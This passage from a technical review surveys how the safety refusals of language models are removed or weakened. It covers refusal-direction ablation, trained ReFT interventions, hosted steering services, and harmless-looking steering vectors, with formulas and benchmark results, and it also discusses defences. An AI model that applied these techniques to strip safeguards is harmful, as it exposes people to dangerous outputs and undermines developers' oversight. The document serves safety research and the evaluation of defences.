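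Other activation interventions cannot be reproduced by editing a matrix or a bias, because these edits apply to every token in the same way. For example, a program could remove the direction only when $r \cdot h$ passes a threshold, only while the model writes its reply, or only in conversations about one subject. A more complex change to the weights might reproduce such an intervention, since a network's non-linear steps can compute conditions, but it would not follow from the formulas above. The same problem arises with ReFT when it acts only at chosen positions.

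### Whether one direction is enough

Arditi and colleagues titled their paper "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction," a strong claim that later researchers have disputed. The dispute is about how many directions in a model are related to refusal and how many an attacker has to remove, two questions that are easy to confuse.

The evidence now favours several refusal directions rather than one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, with the model's weights frozen. They looked for a direction whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests but otherwise changes little, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the trained directions suppressed refusal about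 as well as ablating the difference of averages, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1% unedited, 52.8% after ablation of the averaged direction and 56.7% after ablation of the trained one.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other, a refusal cone is the set of all combinations

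$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

apart from zero, with the requirement that every direction in the set controls refusal. With two basis vectors, the cone is the wedge between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported larger cones than small ones did.

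A cone doesn't by itself prove that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusal. Removing one direction leaves the component along any perpendicular direction unchanged at that point in the network. But later layers compute non-linear functions of the altered vector, and the researchers found that ablating one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in any layer. Several directions met this condition and still suppressed refusal better than random vectors did, though each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than ablating the single averaged direction.

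This is good evidence that refusal has more than one component. But the search used the same target answers for all the directions, and those answers were generated with the help of the original averaged direction. The authors acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms they found are.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. But adding any of the 11 had much the same effect in all three models tested, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in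 the style of refusal they produced. For example, one made the model stress that it isn't human, while another produced moral judgements.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The table shows what share of previously refused requests, drawn from a mixed pool, the model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
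| From hate speech refusals | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Directions from one category transferred badly to others. But the last row also comes from a single direction, so an attacker who averages over a varied enough set of refused requests still needs to remove only one. The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the top row.

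Joad and colleagues explain this with SAE features. The 11 directions combine a shared core of features and a long tail specific to certain topics or styles. A direction computed from mixed examples would mainly capture the core.

So a model can represent refusal in many dimensions and still lose most of its refusal behavior when one direction is removed. Young similarly concludes in a review of the debate that a multi-dimensional representation does not show that several directions must be removed. Ordinary steering can also weaken refusal using vectors that barely align with the refusal direction.

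### Newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for later or larger models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases, with 972 harmful requests that were not used to make the edits. The table gives the share of requests each model refused, as judged by the WildGuard classifier. "Average difference" is a tuned form of the original method, "refined" is a version that limits side effects on the weights, and "several" removes up to four directions.

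| Model | Unedited | Average difference | Refined, one direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B (2025) | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (2025) | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
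| Mistral-Small-2409 (2024) | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (2025) | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

In seven of the ten models, the refined edit of one direction left less refusal than removing several directions did, so how carefully an attacker removes a direction seems to matter at least as much as how many they remove.

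Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. Averaged over the direction-based methods, the refusal that remained after editing rose by 36.9 points from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3.1 but fell by 1.2 points between the Mistral releases. Only the OLMo increase exceeded the variation between repeated runs under both of Young's estimates. In the Gemma pair, the average rose slightly, and the whole increase came from requests for malicious code. On the public benchmarks, less refusal remained in the newer Gemma than in the older one.

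The architectural problem described earlier explains part of the resistance in Gemma and OLMo. When Young corrected the refined edit for the stored factors, refusal fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma 4 and 7.5 points on Olmo 3.1. But the correction also lowered Gemma 4's scores on tests of general ability by an average of 21.4 points, and most of Olmo 3.1's resistance remained.

Young also tried an edit that uses no refusal direction. It optimises each matrix so that the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, which places it somewhere between abliteration and fine-tuning. After this edit, Gemma 4 refused only 0.6% of requests and Olmo 3.1 refused 10.8%, but Qwen3.8 refused 40.4%. Removing a direction may therefore fail on a model where another edit works, and the reverse also happens.

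The study is a preprint by a single author, most of its results rest on one run per model and method, and nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand. It also capped how far an edit could change the model's harmless outputs, so the table understates what a less careful attacker could do. Abliterated versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that other people had already published refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the same requests, respectively, and their average scores on general ability stayed within a point of the originals.

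## ReFT: interventions that are trained

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a refusal direction, but then removed it with the ordinary ablation formula. ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, trains the whole rule that changes the activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, proposed it as a cheaper replacement for LoRA and tested it on ordinary tasks such as common-sense questions and arithmetic. As with ITI, an attacker can use the same method with different examples. (The defence in *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation* (2025) has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.)

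### The formula

The idea behind ReFT comes from an experiment in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. A researcher runs a model on two texts and copies part of an activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes as it would for the second text, that part of the activation probably represents the relevant concept. The edited activation is $h + R^\top(Rs - Rh)$, where $h$ is the activation from the first run, $s$ is the activation from the second, and $R$ picks out the part to copy.

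The main version of ReFT, called LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), does without the second text. It computes the replacement value from $h$ itself, using a rule it has learned:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

- $h$ is the residual stream of one token after a chosen layer, a vector of $d$ numbers.
- $R$ is a matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns. Its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so $Rh$ lists how far $h$ extends along each row. The number $r$, called the rank, is small.
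- $W$ is a second matrix of the same shape, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. Together they compute the values that will replace $Rh$.

Multiplying by $R^\top$ maps the correction back to the activation's full dimension. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix, $R\,\Phi(h) = Wh + b$. The intervention therefore sets the activation's components along the rows of $R$ to $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

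Take a stream of two numbers and a one-dimensional subspace, with $R = (0.6, 0.8)$, $W = (0, 1)$ and $b = 1$. For $h = (1, 3)$ the current value is $Rh = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3$ and the new value is $Wh + b = 3 + 1 = 4$. LoReFT adds the difference along $R$:

$$\Phi(h) = (1, 3) + (4 - 3) \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 3.8)$$

The same rule treats other activations differently.

| $h$ | $Rh$ | $Wh + b$ | $\Phi(h)$ |
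|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 3)$ | 3 | 4 | $(1.6, 3.8)$ |
| $(2, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | $(2, 1)$ |
| $(3, -1)$ | 1 | 0 | $(2.4, -1.8)$ |

The intervention pushes the first activation forwards along $R$, leaves the second unchanged and pushes the third backwards. A steering vector would move all three by the same amount.

Steering and ablation are special cases of LoReFT. Setting $W = R$ gives $h + R^\top b$, which adds a constant vector, as steering does. If $R$ has one row, setting $W$ and $b$ to zero gives $h - R^\top R h$, which is the refusal ablation formula. An attacker who trains LoReFT therefore searches a set of changes that includes these simpler attacks at the layers and tokens where LoReFT acts.

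### Training it

Wu and colleagues keep the model's weights frozen and train only $\phi = \{R, W, b\}$. For a prompt $x$ with a target answer of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the training looks for

$$\min_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\Phi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $p_\Phi$ is the probability the model gives with the intervention running. This is essentially the objective that Qi and colleagues wrote down for the fine-tuning attack, with $\phi$ in place of the change to the weights. It also needs the same kind of data. Unlike refusal ablation, an attack with ReFT therefore needs compliant answers to harmful requests, and enough computing power for gradient descent.

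The intervention changes the activations of only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation does not grow with the prompt's length. The reply still changes, even though the intervention does not edit its tokens, because the attention blocks in later layers use the altered activations. Altering a single token always worked less well than altering several.

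*ReFT* also describes a simpler variant, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction of $Rh$ and the requirement of right angles:

$$\Phi(h) = h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b)$$

Apart from the constant $b$, this has the form of a LoRA correction, but it acts on the residual stream at chosen tokens instead of on a stored matrix. It trains faster and usually scores slightly lower.

### How it compares with LoRA

One LoReFT intervention of rank 4 on a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has $2 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 + 4 = 32{,}772$ trainable parameters. The table shows the total trainable parameters as a share of the model's weights, alongside the scores. The common sense score is the average accuracy on eight sets of questions, and the arithmetic score is the average on four. The instructions score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

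| Task | Model | LoRA: share trained | LoRA: score | LoReFT: share trained | LoReFT: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 74.7% | 0.031% | 80.2% |
| Common sense | Llama-3 8B | 0.700% | 80.8% | 0.026% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 46.9% | 0.031% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 0.670% | 51.1% | 0.025% | 49.6% |
| Instructions | Llama-2 7B | 0.1245% | 81.5% | 0.0039% | 85.6% |

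The paper claims that LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The 65-fold figure comes from the instruction test, where a half-sized version of LoReFT still scored 84.1%. Another version, trained on only 1,000 examples for 18 minutes on one GPU, scored 81.9% and took up about one megabyte.

LoReFT's accuracy advantage over LoRA is less certain than its saving in size. Wu and colleagues took the LoRA scores from earlier papers and trained LoReFT for more passes over the common-sense data. When they matched the amount of training, LoReFT's score on LLaMA-7B fell only to 79.5%, so longer training explains little of the gap. DoRA, an improved form of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT, with 85.2% on Llama-3 8B. On text-classification tasks with much smaller models, LoReFT and LoRA scored about the same.

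LoReFT's weakness in arithmetic may matter for attacks. Arithmetic problems need several steps of written reasoning, and the paper suggests that an intervention on the prompt loses influence as the output grows longer. But LoReFT did well on the instruction test, which also involved long answers.

Researchers still use ReFT. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. *HEFT* (2025) lists later variants for combining several skills and for training across many separate computers.

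### Whether the weights can hold it

An attacker can store a constant steering vector in a bias and refusal ablation in the model's matrices. To see whether LoReFT can go the same way, multiply out its formula:

$$\Phi(h) = (I - R^\top R + R^\top W)\,h + R^\top b = Mh + c$$

This is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant. In the example above,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.12 \\ -0.48 & 1.16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = (0.6, 0.8)$$

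Suppose LoReFT acts just after a feed-forward block, which receives the stream $x$ and adds $u = Vt$, where $V$ is its output matrix. Then $h = x + u$ and

$$\Phi(x + u) = Mx + Mu + c$$

Two of the three terms are easy to store. Replacing $V$ with $MV$ makes the block output $Mu$, and $c$ can go into the block's bias. But the sum now contains $x$ where it should contain $Mx$. The skip connection carries $x$ past the block and adds it to the block's output without multiplying it by anything, so the file holds no numbers that an attacker could edit to turn $x$ into $Mx$. Wu and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, saying that LoRA can't be applied to the residual stream because the stream is "weightless".

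With $x = (1, 1)$ and $u = (0, 2)$, LoReFT should produce $(1.6, 3.8)$, as before. The edited block outputs $Mu + c = (0.84, 3.12)$, so the stream becomes $(1.84, 4.12)$. The error, $(0.24, 0.32)$, equals $x - Mx$.

Steering avoids this problem because its $M$ is the identity matrix. Abliteration avoids it because the edits to the embedding matrix and every earlier block have already removed the refusal direction from $x$, so $Mx = x$. With a trained LoReFT intervention, $Mx$ generally differs from $x$.

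If $M$ has an inverse, an attacker could also leave the stream alone and rewrite all the later matrices, so that those that read from the stream multiply it by $M$ first and those that write to it multiply their output by $M^{-1}$. This would be exactly equivalent to the intervention in a network without normalisation. But transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard size before each block reads it, and $h$ and $Mh + c$ generally have different sizes, so the two are no longer equivalent.

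The choice of tokens is a separate obstacle, because a stored matrix acts on every token while ReFT acts on only a few. Wu and colleagues give this as their main reason for not calling ReFT another weight-based method. An attacker could still train the weights to imitate a ReFT intervention, or add a new layer to the file and use a program that supports it. But they generally can't calculate an exact equivalent within the existing weights. ReFT is therefore the most clearly activation-based intervention covered so far.

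### ReFT as an attack on safety training

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a study from Palisade Research, tested this directly by removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B and 70B with ReFT, refusal ablation, and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The ReFT attack trained on about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six of HarmBench's seven categories of harm, weighted equally. It leaves out copyright, which HarmBench scores differently.

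| Model | Unmodified | QLoRA | ReFT | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 92.9% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.2% | 96.4% | 86.0% | 92.3% |

On the smaller model, the three attacks were about equally successful. On the larger one, ReFT was less successful than the other two, mostly on requests about cybercrime, misinformation and general harm, but its success rate was still far above the unmodified model's.

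ReFT barely changed most scores on general ability, but it lowered the score on a shortened GSM8K from 76.0% to 70.4% on the 8B model and from 91.6% to 83.8% on the 70B model. This is consistent with the weakness in arithmetic described above, although QLoRA also lowered both scores. More surprisingly, ReFT cut the success rate in the copyright category, where a model succeeds only by reproducing protected text accurately, from 27% to 2% on the 8B model and from 33% to 1% on the 70B model. Neither of the other attacks caused a drop that large. The intervention may interfere with reciting long passages from memory, but Volkov does not explain the result.

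These are early results from one author, on models from 2024. The success rate counts attempts to answer and doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and Volkov listed better benchmarking of ReFT as future work. Still, these problems can't explain so large a gap between the attacked and unmodified models, so ordinary safety training does not withstand ReFT.

### Whether fine-tuning defences should stop it

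Llama 3 had no special protection against retraining, and a search found no published test of ReFT on a model with such protection. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares six training methods for removing a model's safety behaviour, but not ReFT. The closest tests are of attacks that train a different kind of change, such as the attack on input embeddings in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark. We can therefore only infer whether a fine-tuning defence would stop ReFT.

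*Safety Anchor* (2026) sorts the defences into methods that limit how far the weights move from the safe model, methods that counter particular directions of harmful gradients, and methods that limit how far the hidden states drift. The first group can't stop an attacker who never changes the weights, which is one reason to expect the defences to fail. Some of these limits also apply only while a provider is fine-tuning the model for a customer, so they would not be running on an attacker's own machine.

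The argument on the other side is that ReFT still has to learn from the defended model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the residual stream just after some block, which means the direction in which a small change to the stream would raise the loss fastest. If the block adds $Vt$ to the stream, then for one token

$$\text{gradient for } V = g\,t^\top, \qquad \text{gradient for } b = R\,g$$

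The left-hand formula is for fine-tuning, and the right-hand one is for a LoReFT intervention placed after the same block. Both contain $g$, which comes from backpropagation through all the later layers. A defence that made $g$ tiny or misleading whenever the target is a harmful answer would slow down both attacks.

This shows that a defence could hinder ReFT without being designed to, but not that any existing defence does. If a developer has trained a model to resist a certain number of fine-tuning steps, that resistance may not carry over to training steps on $R$, $W$ and $b$, which can change the residual stream in ways that no edit to the existing weights can reproduce exactly.

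Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RepNoise and TAR, which were designed to survive fine-tuning. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. One of these left the weights unchanged and trained a change to the hidden activations, optimised to work on any prompt. Fine-tuning on biology texts was especially effective. When the researchers compared which attacks worked on which models, the main pattern suggested a divide between the two versions of that fine-tuning attack and all the others, including the activation attack. Resistance to one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to resistance to the other. But the experiment tested suppressed knowledge, not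 refusal, and its activation attack was not LoReFT.

For an open-weight model, there is a stronger case for testing a defence against ReFT than for assuming the defence already covers it, because anyone who can run a LoRA attack has the data, hardware and access that ReFT needs.

### Trained interventions as a defence

Developers can also train an intervention to make a model refuse more reliably. *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind ReFT) uses LoReFT to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The researchers first trained simple classifiers on the activations of four models. From about the tenth or eleventh layer onwards, the classifiers distinguished jailbreak prompts from both harmless requests and openly harmful ones with more than 95% accuracy. This suggests why jailbreaks work, since a model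 that refuses an openly harmful request may not treat the disguised version as the same request.

SafeInt applies LoReFT to the last token of the prompt at one middle layer. It trains the intervention to make jailbreak prompts look like openly harmful requests in later layers, and penalises changes to the activations of requests that are harmless or already openly harmful. SafeInt lowered Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, from 5.21 to 5.09 with this penalty and to 4.09 without it.

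SafeInt's training used jailbreaks from only one attack, GCG, which appends an optimised string to a request. On 50 harmful instructions, SafeInt cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 90% to 0%. It also worked on attacks absent from the training data, cutting AutoDAN's success rate from 82% to 2% and TAP's from 84% to 8%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the highest success rate among the six attacks was 34% without SafeInt, and all six were 0% with it. When the attackers optimised their prompts against the defended Vicuna, GCG still failed every time and AutoDAN reached at most 6%.

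These were all prompt attacks. SafeInt's intervention runs beside the model, so anyone who downloads both can leave it out. It is better suited to a hosted service, where the provider controls the code. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune the model itself, using a loss inspired by activation steering, and report reductions of up to 95% in jailbreak success. That change is in the weights, so an attacker can't remove it just by leaving out extra code.

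## Ordinary steering that weakens refusal

The attacks described so far used interventions built to weaken refusal. But steering can also weaken refusal when the person applying it wants something harmless, such as text on a particular theme or answers in a fixed format. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions and towards harmless concepts, and counted how often the models then answered harmful requests.

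### Random directions and SAE features

The experiments covered models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and Falcon-H1 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. At one layer, the researchers added $\alpha v$ to the residual stream of every token in the prompt and the reply, where $v$ has length 1. Activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others, so they set the strength relative to the typical size:

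$$\alpha = c\,\mu_\ell$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the activation vectors at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a chosen multiplier. If the average length is 20 and $c = 0.5$, the added vector has length 10, whatever its direction.

A vector of that size changes the activation substantially. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so the new activation has a length of about $\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$ and points about 27 degrees away from the old one. Because the next block rescales the stream before processing it, the original activation's contents also shrink by about 11%.

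Besides random directions, Korznikov and colleagues steered with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Goodfire had trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, which span ten categories. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies, with instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. Without steering, the compliance rate was 0%.

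Random steering raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests to between 1% and 13%, according to the abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* in the ICLR 2026 conference listing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overall rate was 4.6% at a strength that reduced MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen almost nothing wrong. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reported 2% to 27%, but it used stronger steering, so the lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

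Steering with SAE features made the model comply slightly more often than steering with random directions, by one to four percentage points. So knowing which concept a direction stands for did not make it safer to add. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one of the 100 requests, and the most effective one made it answer 35.

In the February 2026 revision, the text gives 353 as the number of features that broke five or more requests, but a figure caption gives 668. The first version also gave 668, for its stronger steering, so the caption is probably left over from that version and 353 is the current figure. Random directions had a similar effect on this model, with 387 out of 1,000 breaking five or more requests, although the researchers applied them at a different layer.

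Rates this low are reliable only if the judge makes few mistakes. Korznikov and colleagues had humans check 100 replies that the judge had marked harmful, one for each request, and found that it was correct on 94. If the same error rate applied throughout, the 4.6% would fall to about 4.3%. They did not report a similar check of replies marked safe, so the true rate could be higher if the judge missed harmful answers. Since the sample included a reply marked harmful for each of the 100 requests, every request must have had at least one random direction that appeared to work on it.

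A 4.6% success rate is poor for an attacker who holds the weights, because refusal ablation gets most harmful requests answered with a single direction. But an attacker can try many directions. If each had an independent 4.6% chance of working, 15 attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success, though the odds would be worse for harder requests. Korznikov and colleagues also found that weak directions can be combined into a more general one. The combined direction raised compliance from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and reached 50.4% on Llama-3.1-70B, about double the random rate, but it did worse on Qwen2.5-32B.

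### Why features are hard to screen

Feature labels are little help to a company that offers steering and wants to remove the dangerous features, because the features that weakened refusal most stood for harmless concepts. One represented "brand identity", which a customer might reasonably use to control the style of marketing text.

Comparing features with the refusal direction doesn't identify the harmful ones either. For the 30 most harmful features, the average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.027, and for the strongest feature it was 0.005. At a similarity of 0.027, even an added vector as long as the activation itself would move the activation along the refusal direction by less than 3% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these features interfere with refusal in some more complex way, through the network's non-linear parts, but they did not identify the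 mechanism.

The remaining option is to test each feature on harmful requests, which works only if results on a few requests predict results on the rest. To check this, the researchers took features that had made the model comply with a request in one category and calculated how often they did the same for a random request from another. The probabilities were low, often close to the ordinary rate for the second category, so a feature that doesn't make the model comply with any request about fraud may still make it comply with one about malware.

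Short tests can catch the worst features but let through many of the weaker ones, which are far more common. Suppose a feature breaks 5 of the 100 requests, and a company tests it on 10 chosen at random from the 100. The feature passes if all 10 come from the 95 it doesn't break, which happens 58% of the time. The strongest feature, which breaks 35, would pass only about 1% of the time.

Testing on all 100 requests would catch more failures, but removing every feature that failed would leave fewer than a fifth of the original thousand. The remaining features would have been tested at only one strength and only on those requests. A company could reasonably tolerate a feature that makes the model answer one harmful request in 100, especially if it also filters the replies, but it could not call the remaining list safe.

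### A customer who cannot touch the weights

Korznikov and colleagues also tried the "brand identity" feature on Goodfire's hosted steering service, which ran Llama-3.1-8B, using the default steering settings. The paper prints replies to five harmful requests, and the model complied with all of them. Some replies opened with a disclaimer before giving the harmful content, and others presented the content as fiction.

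Steering along a direction with a harmless name was enough to produce these answers, despite the safeguards that Goodfire described. Keeping the weights private and blocking fine-tuning therefore do not protect a model that customers can steer.

The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The researchers chose a feature they already knew was effective, because Goodfire had published the autoencoder and they could search it on their own machines. A customer without a copy of the autoencoder would have to send many harmful requests through the service, where the host could notice them. The service is now deprecated, so the result matters mainly to anyone designing a similar one.

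### Vectors built to be useful

In the Goodfire test, the customer chose the steering. A developer can also steer a model before offering it to the public, which exposes the steered model to attackers who can only send text. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, using two vectors that a developer might want.

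The compliance vector was meant to reduce needless refusals. Its data came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a compliant answer. The JSON vector was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. For this one, the researchers compared activations for the same requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They then set the activation's component along the resulting direction $u$ to $\bar z$, its average value when the instruction is present:

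$$h' = h + (\bar z - u \cdot h)\,u$$

This is a special case of LoReFT, with $R = u^\top$, $W = 0$ and $b = \bar z$, although the researchers calculated it from averages instead of training it.

As intended, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, from 9% to 6% on Llama 2 and from 2% to 0% on Llama 3, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. But both also raised the attack success rate on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, even when the requests were unaltered. On Llama 3, the compliance vector raised that rate from 2% to 38.5% while preventing only two needless refusals per hundred harmless requests. On Llama 2, the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5%.

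The compliance result is not very surprising, since the vector comes from contrasting refusal with compliance and is therefore a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more informative because none of its data concerned safety.

Xiong and colleagues then attacked the steered models with CoP, an automated method that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model answers. CoP's success rate on Llama 2 was 77% without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also worked better on the steered model, but the researchers ran them on only 50 requests. With the JSON vector, PAIR succeeded on two more requests and TAP on three, which could easily be chance.

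These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* extends the claim to vectors that improve truthfulness and reasoning. ITI was designed to improve truthfulness.

A more careful developer might build the vector to preserve refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé tested whether this is enough, using five steering methods to reduce needless refusals, including a one-dimensional version of ReFT. Four methods included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to imitate. The fifth used a direction perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal. The table gives each model's score without steering, followed by the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. The first results column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered. The other two give the shares of replies to harmful requests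 that Llama Guard 2 did not mark as harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe, direct harmful requests | Safe, with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

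Most of the changes were small on direct harmful requests, and some were improvements. When a jailbreak prompt was added before the same requests, every method made every model less safe. Llama-3.1-8B fell 19 to 30 points in the table from a starting score of 55%, which Goyal and Daumé describe as a loss of 35% to 55% because they measure it relative to that starting score. The method built around a perpendicular direction still lowered that model's score by 25 points.

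Harmful requests without jailbreaks were enough to reveal the damage in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but in Goyal and Daumé's, a developer who tested only those requests could have approved a vector that made jailbreaks much more effective. The extra refusal examples may explain some of the difference, but the studies also used different judges and chose steering strengths differently. Either way, a developer has to test the steered model itself, both with and without jailbreaks, because results from the unsteered model don't apply to it.

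Steering also has side effects on behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how steering against bias, harmful output or hallucination affects secondary behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### How a harmless vector can weaken refusal

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the beginning of the reply. The probability of a reply $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

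$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x) \times P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k})$$

The first factor covers the opening $k$ tokens, and the second covers everything after them. If safety training mostly affects the opening, a model that begins with "Sorry" will go on to refuse, while one that begins differently will tend to answer. For example, suppose a model avoids a refusal opening 2% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 90% of those cases, or 1.8% overall. If steering raises the 2% to 40%, harmful answers rise to 36%, even though the 90% rate hasn't changed.

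This would explain why a formatting vector can be harmful, since a JSON reply starts with a bracket and a typical refusal does not. To test this, the researchers measured how much steering changed the model's probabilities at each position in a reply. The change was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off, as expected.

They also propose that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. Suppose refusal depends on whether a score $w \cdot h$ passes some threshold, where $w$ is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering changes the score to

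$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

If $w \cdot v$ is negative and $\alpha$ is large enough, a harmful request drops below the threshold. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations, each vector moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side. Because t-SNE distorts distances, this is weaker evidence than the measurements on the first tokens.

Goyal and Daumé's explanation for jailbreaks is similar. In Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful requests had activations much closer to those of harmless requests when they included a jailbreak prompt. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests with similar activations to harmless ones will also make it more willing to answer these harmful requests.

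The threshold explanation works only when the vector has a component along $w$. If $w$ is close to the refusal direction, the explanation can't account for the SAE features in *The Rogue Scalpel*, which were almost perpendicular to that direction. By contrast, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, attribute the changes in safety they found to overlap with the directions involved in refusal. They tested ordinary averaged vectors on six models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Depending on the vector, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. For example, steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised attack success from 4% to 42%, and adding simple prompt attacks raised it to 80%.

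Both findings could be right, because the vectors came from different sources. A vector averaged over contrasting answers can easily pick up some of the difference between cooperative and uncooperative replies, and the threshold formula would then apply. Random directions and most SAE features have no such component, but adding a large one may disrupt the later computation that produces a refusal. This would fit the effect sizes, which are generally much smaller for random directions than for the worst averaged vectors. If so, a developer could repair only some vectors by removing their overlap with refusal.

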